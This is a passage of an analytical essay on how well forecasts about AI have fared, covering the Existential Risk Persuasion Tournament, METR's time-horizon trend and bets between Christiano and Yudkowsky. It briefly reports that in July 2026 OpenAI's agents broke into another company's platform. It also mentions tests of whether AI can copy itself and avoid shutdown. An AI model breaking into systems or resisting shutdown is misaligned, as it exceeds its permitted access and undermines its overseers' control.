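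Some of this evidence also has to be gathered again for each new model. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year, over enormous and varied use. On 15 January 1990 a fault spread through the long-distance network and blocked tens of millions of calls in about nine hours. Engineers traced it to a software update installed the month before.

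## How forecasts based on past cases have fared on AI

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. The superforecasters who took part had earned that title on questions with many past cases, such as elections and the price of gold. Their results are therefore an indirect test of how well starting from past cases works on AI.

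### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. According to a post on the EA Forum, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (which the institute defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100.

Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about the procedure in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Forecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the institute merged these teams, and in the fourth each team read what the others had concluded. Forecasters could revise their numbers at every stage, and the institute paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

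The AI experts' median estimate fell from 6 percent in the first stage to 3 percent in the last, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger isn't sure that persuasion explains even this narrowing, because news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts. Some exchanges were unproductive. In one, an expert relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

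Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that forecasters looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would arrive to prove them wrong. They note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief in something like the Listener's five stages, where AI systems look harmless until late.

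### How much of the gap came from base rates

Both groups gave about 0.004 percent for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which scientists can estimate from long records, so the experts did not inflate every risk. They disagreed with the superforecasters where there was no agreed base rate. For nuclear war, for example, the experts gave 0.5 percent and the superforecasters 0.07 percent.

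In 2023 the institute tried to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, argue and forecast for eight weeks, according to another post on the EA Forum. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public.

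Both groups argued from past cases. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, the class Freitas-Groff trusts most. The sceptics trusted theoretical arguments with many steps less, so some of the gap may come from how much weight each group gave to past cases of any kind. But much of it looks like reference class tennis, and eight weeks of careful discussion did not resolve it.

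The choice of reference class seems to have mostly affected predictions about timing. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

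The estimates are also less reliable than their precision implies. Members of the public first gave a median estimate of 2 percent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. After the institute showed them the known probabilities of several rare events, their median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

Comparisons like these can help. Karger asked Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. But when the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list it showed the public, several people picked the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. It would be a mistake to treat either 2 percent or 1 in 30 million as a measurement.

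### The questions that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the four AI results that occurred. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, where AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025.

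| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, we could divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiply the four ratios. That gives about 65, which would be strong evidence in favour of the experts. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and if they count as one surprise, the ratio is only between two and four.

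Both groups underestimated progress on AI but overestimated it on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than actually was, and the experts were again further off. On all these AI and climate questions, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

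Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that even the median beat extending the trend.

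The institute also checked whether people who did well on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. It found correlations close to zero, so the scores are little help in deciding whose estimates of extinction risk to believe.

Forecasters who did best on a different measure had given lower estimates of the risk. Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. The top fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088 percent, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 percent. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. In addition, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and many had been discussing forecasts together for years.

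### Does faster progress mean greater danger?

The superforecasters underrated AI's progress, but that does not by itself show that they underrated its danger, because they thought extinction unlikely even if AGI arrived. In a survey after the tournament, those who responded gave a 0.225 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and 1 percent when asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The AI experts gave 2 and 6 percent.

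If recent progress convinced every superforecaster that AGI would arrive by 2070, their answers suggest that their estimate of the risk would rise more than fourfold but still be only a sixth of the experts'. The real shift could be larger, since people may be poor judges of how they would change their minds. The rest of the disagreement is about whether such systems would have dangerous goals, whether they could kill nearly everyone, and how well people would respond. An AI winning a medal in mathematics does little to settle these questions, and the experts' better forecasts of test scores are weak evidence that they are right about extinction.

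Participants in the 2023 study looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would close only about 5 percent of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 for a typical pair. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities were not good ones for this purpose.

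The average is low partly because the sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1 percent chance. The finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform, which is related but not the same as surviving an attempt to shut the system down.

### Extending a trend

Extending a trend is also forecasting from past cases. The cases are earlier measurements of the same quantity, so they resemble the next measurement more than railways or electricity resemble AI.

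METR's series on AI *time horizons* is a good example. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's earlier estimate that this length doubled every seven months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The table shows the horizons that different growth rates would have produced over those twenty months.

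| Assumption from March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 109 days | 48 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 115 hours |
| METR's measurement | Up to 27 hours |

A forecast based on the seven-month rate is too low by a factor of about four. A forecaster who reasoned that technologies usually change slowly, and allowed for a single doubling, would have made a forecast that was too low by a factor of more than thirteen. The comparison is rough because METR used new, harder tasks for the November measurement.

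Nobody could have used the two faster rates in March 2025, because METR later estimated them for the period since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the doubling time from 109 to 89 days after METR changed the tasks. The same change lowered the estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised it for GPT-5 by 55 percent. METR had to add longer tasks because most of those used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR's *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). People who extend trends therefore also have a reference class problem. They have to choose which years and tasks to count, and small differences in the rate soon produce large differences in the forecast.

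Even people who follow the measurements closely have been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a METR researcher looks back at forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January. By the following month, those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about ten times a year and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR still found a doubling every 3.6 months, which is about the same rate.

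METR mostly measures success on software tasks, so the trend is evidence mostly about those. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A trend can also stop, as the rise in chip speeds did in 2004.

A forecaster should therefore choose a reference class that fits the quantity being forecast. Recent measurements of what AI systems can do are a better guide to what they will be able to do next year than the history of technology in general. The history of electricity may be the better guide to how fast companies will reorganise around AI, because a more capable model doesn't make a company quicker to retrain its staff. There is no series of past measurements for the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Even if a forecaster extrapolates the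 time horizon to 1,000 hours, estimating that chance still requires a theory of what a system with that ability would do.

### The records of individual forecasters

People can also use a forecaster's past predictions as a reference class. Several of the tournament's teams argued that AI would advance slowly because earlier enthusiasts had set dates that passed without result. They had some grounds for this, since in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected human-level AI by about 2010. But the failed dates were evidence against the methods used to set them, and predictions based on measured progress in language models used a different method. Teams that grouped all these predictions together had a reason to discount the evidence that would have helped them most.

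Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied the same kind of test to Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate out of respect for him. The clearest failures Garfinkel lists are early ones. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world to arrive by 2010. In 2001, he thought his own small team would build an AI more capable than people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

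The later examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement having a crucial insight and writing an AI that improves itself. The AI would soon take over, without much computing power. Garfinkel thinks events since then fit Hanson's side better, because progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that he has disowned everything he wrote before 2002 and that the 2001 forecast was presented as only a guess. One defender argued that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, and that people with clean records have often never made a bold claim. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. That seems right, and it means Yudkowsky's record counts against his confidence more than against his arguments.

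Garfinkel said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked. He later added that he should have explained that he found them by reading old papers and discussions and using what first came to mind. He also said that his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky needed more argument. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. A list of failures can support that suspicion but, like the lists of past scares, it can't show how often a forecaster is wrong.

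A fairer comparison has two people forecast the same event in advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano records such a case from November 2021. Christiano, who expected AI to develop more gradually than Eliezer Yudkowsky did, put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8 percent at most. Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more, though he didn't say it was likely. Yudkowsky won the bet, and his forecast was also closer than those of the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

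Christiano had agreed beforehand that a win for Yudkowsky would be worth one *bit* of evidence, enough to double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, because Yudkowsky's forecast of 16 percent was twice Christiano's 8. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano also said that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30 to 50 percent. But he thought it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people already compete, since investment in automated theorem proving had been low. The two had looked for other disagreements that events would settle in time and found hardly any.

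Doubters have lost other bets on the same event. Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, took the other side of the bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Because all these forecasts concern one medal, they provide much less evidence than the same number of forecasts about separate events would.

So some forecasters have expected AI too soon and others too late, mostly in different decades. Correcting for the errors of 1988 to 2010 would have moved every forecast date later, while correcting for the errors since 2021 would move them earlier. The recent errors are the better guide to the next few years because they concern the kind of AI system that developers are still building, but there are few of them. The tournament has produced four scored test results, and the two-person bet has produced one, about an Olympiad that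 the tournament also covered.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions about AI roughly every month. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts put it at 9 percent.

Forecasts of disaster will take far longer to score. The AI experts gave a 0.35 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01 percent. If no such disaster happens by then, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour will be only 1.003, which is too close to 1 to show which group forecast better.
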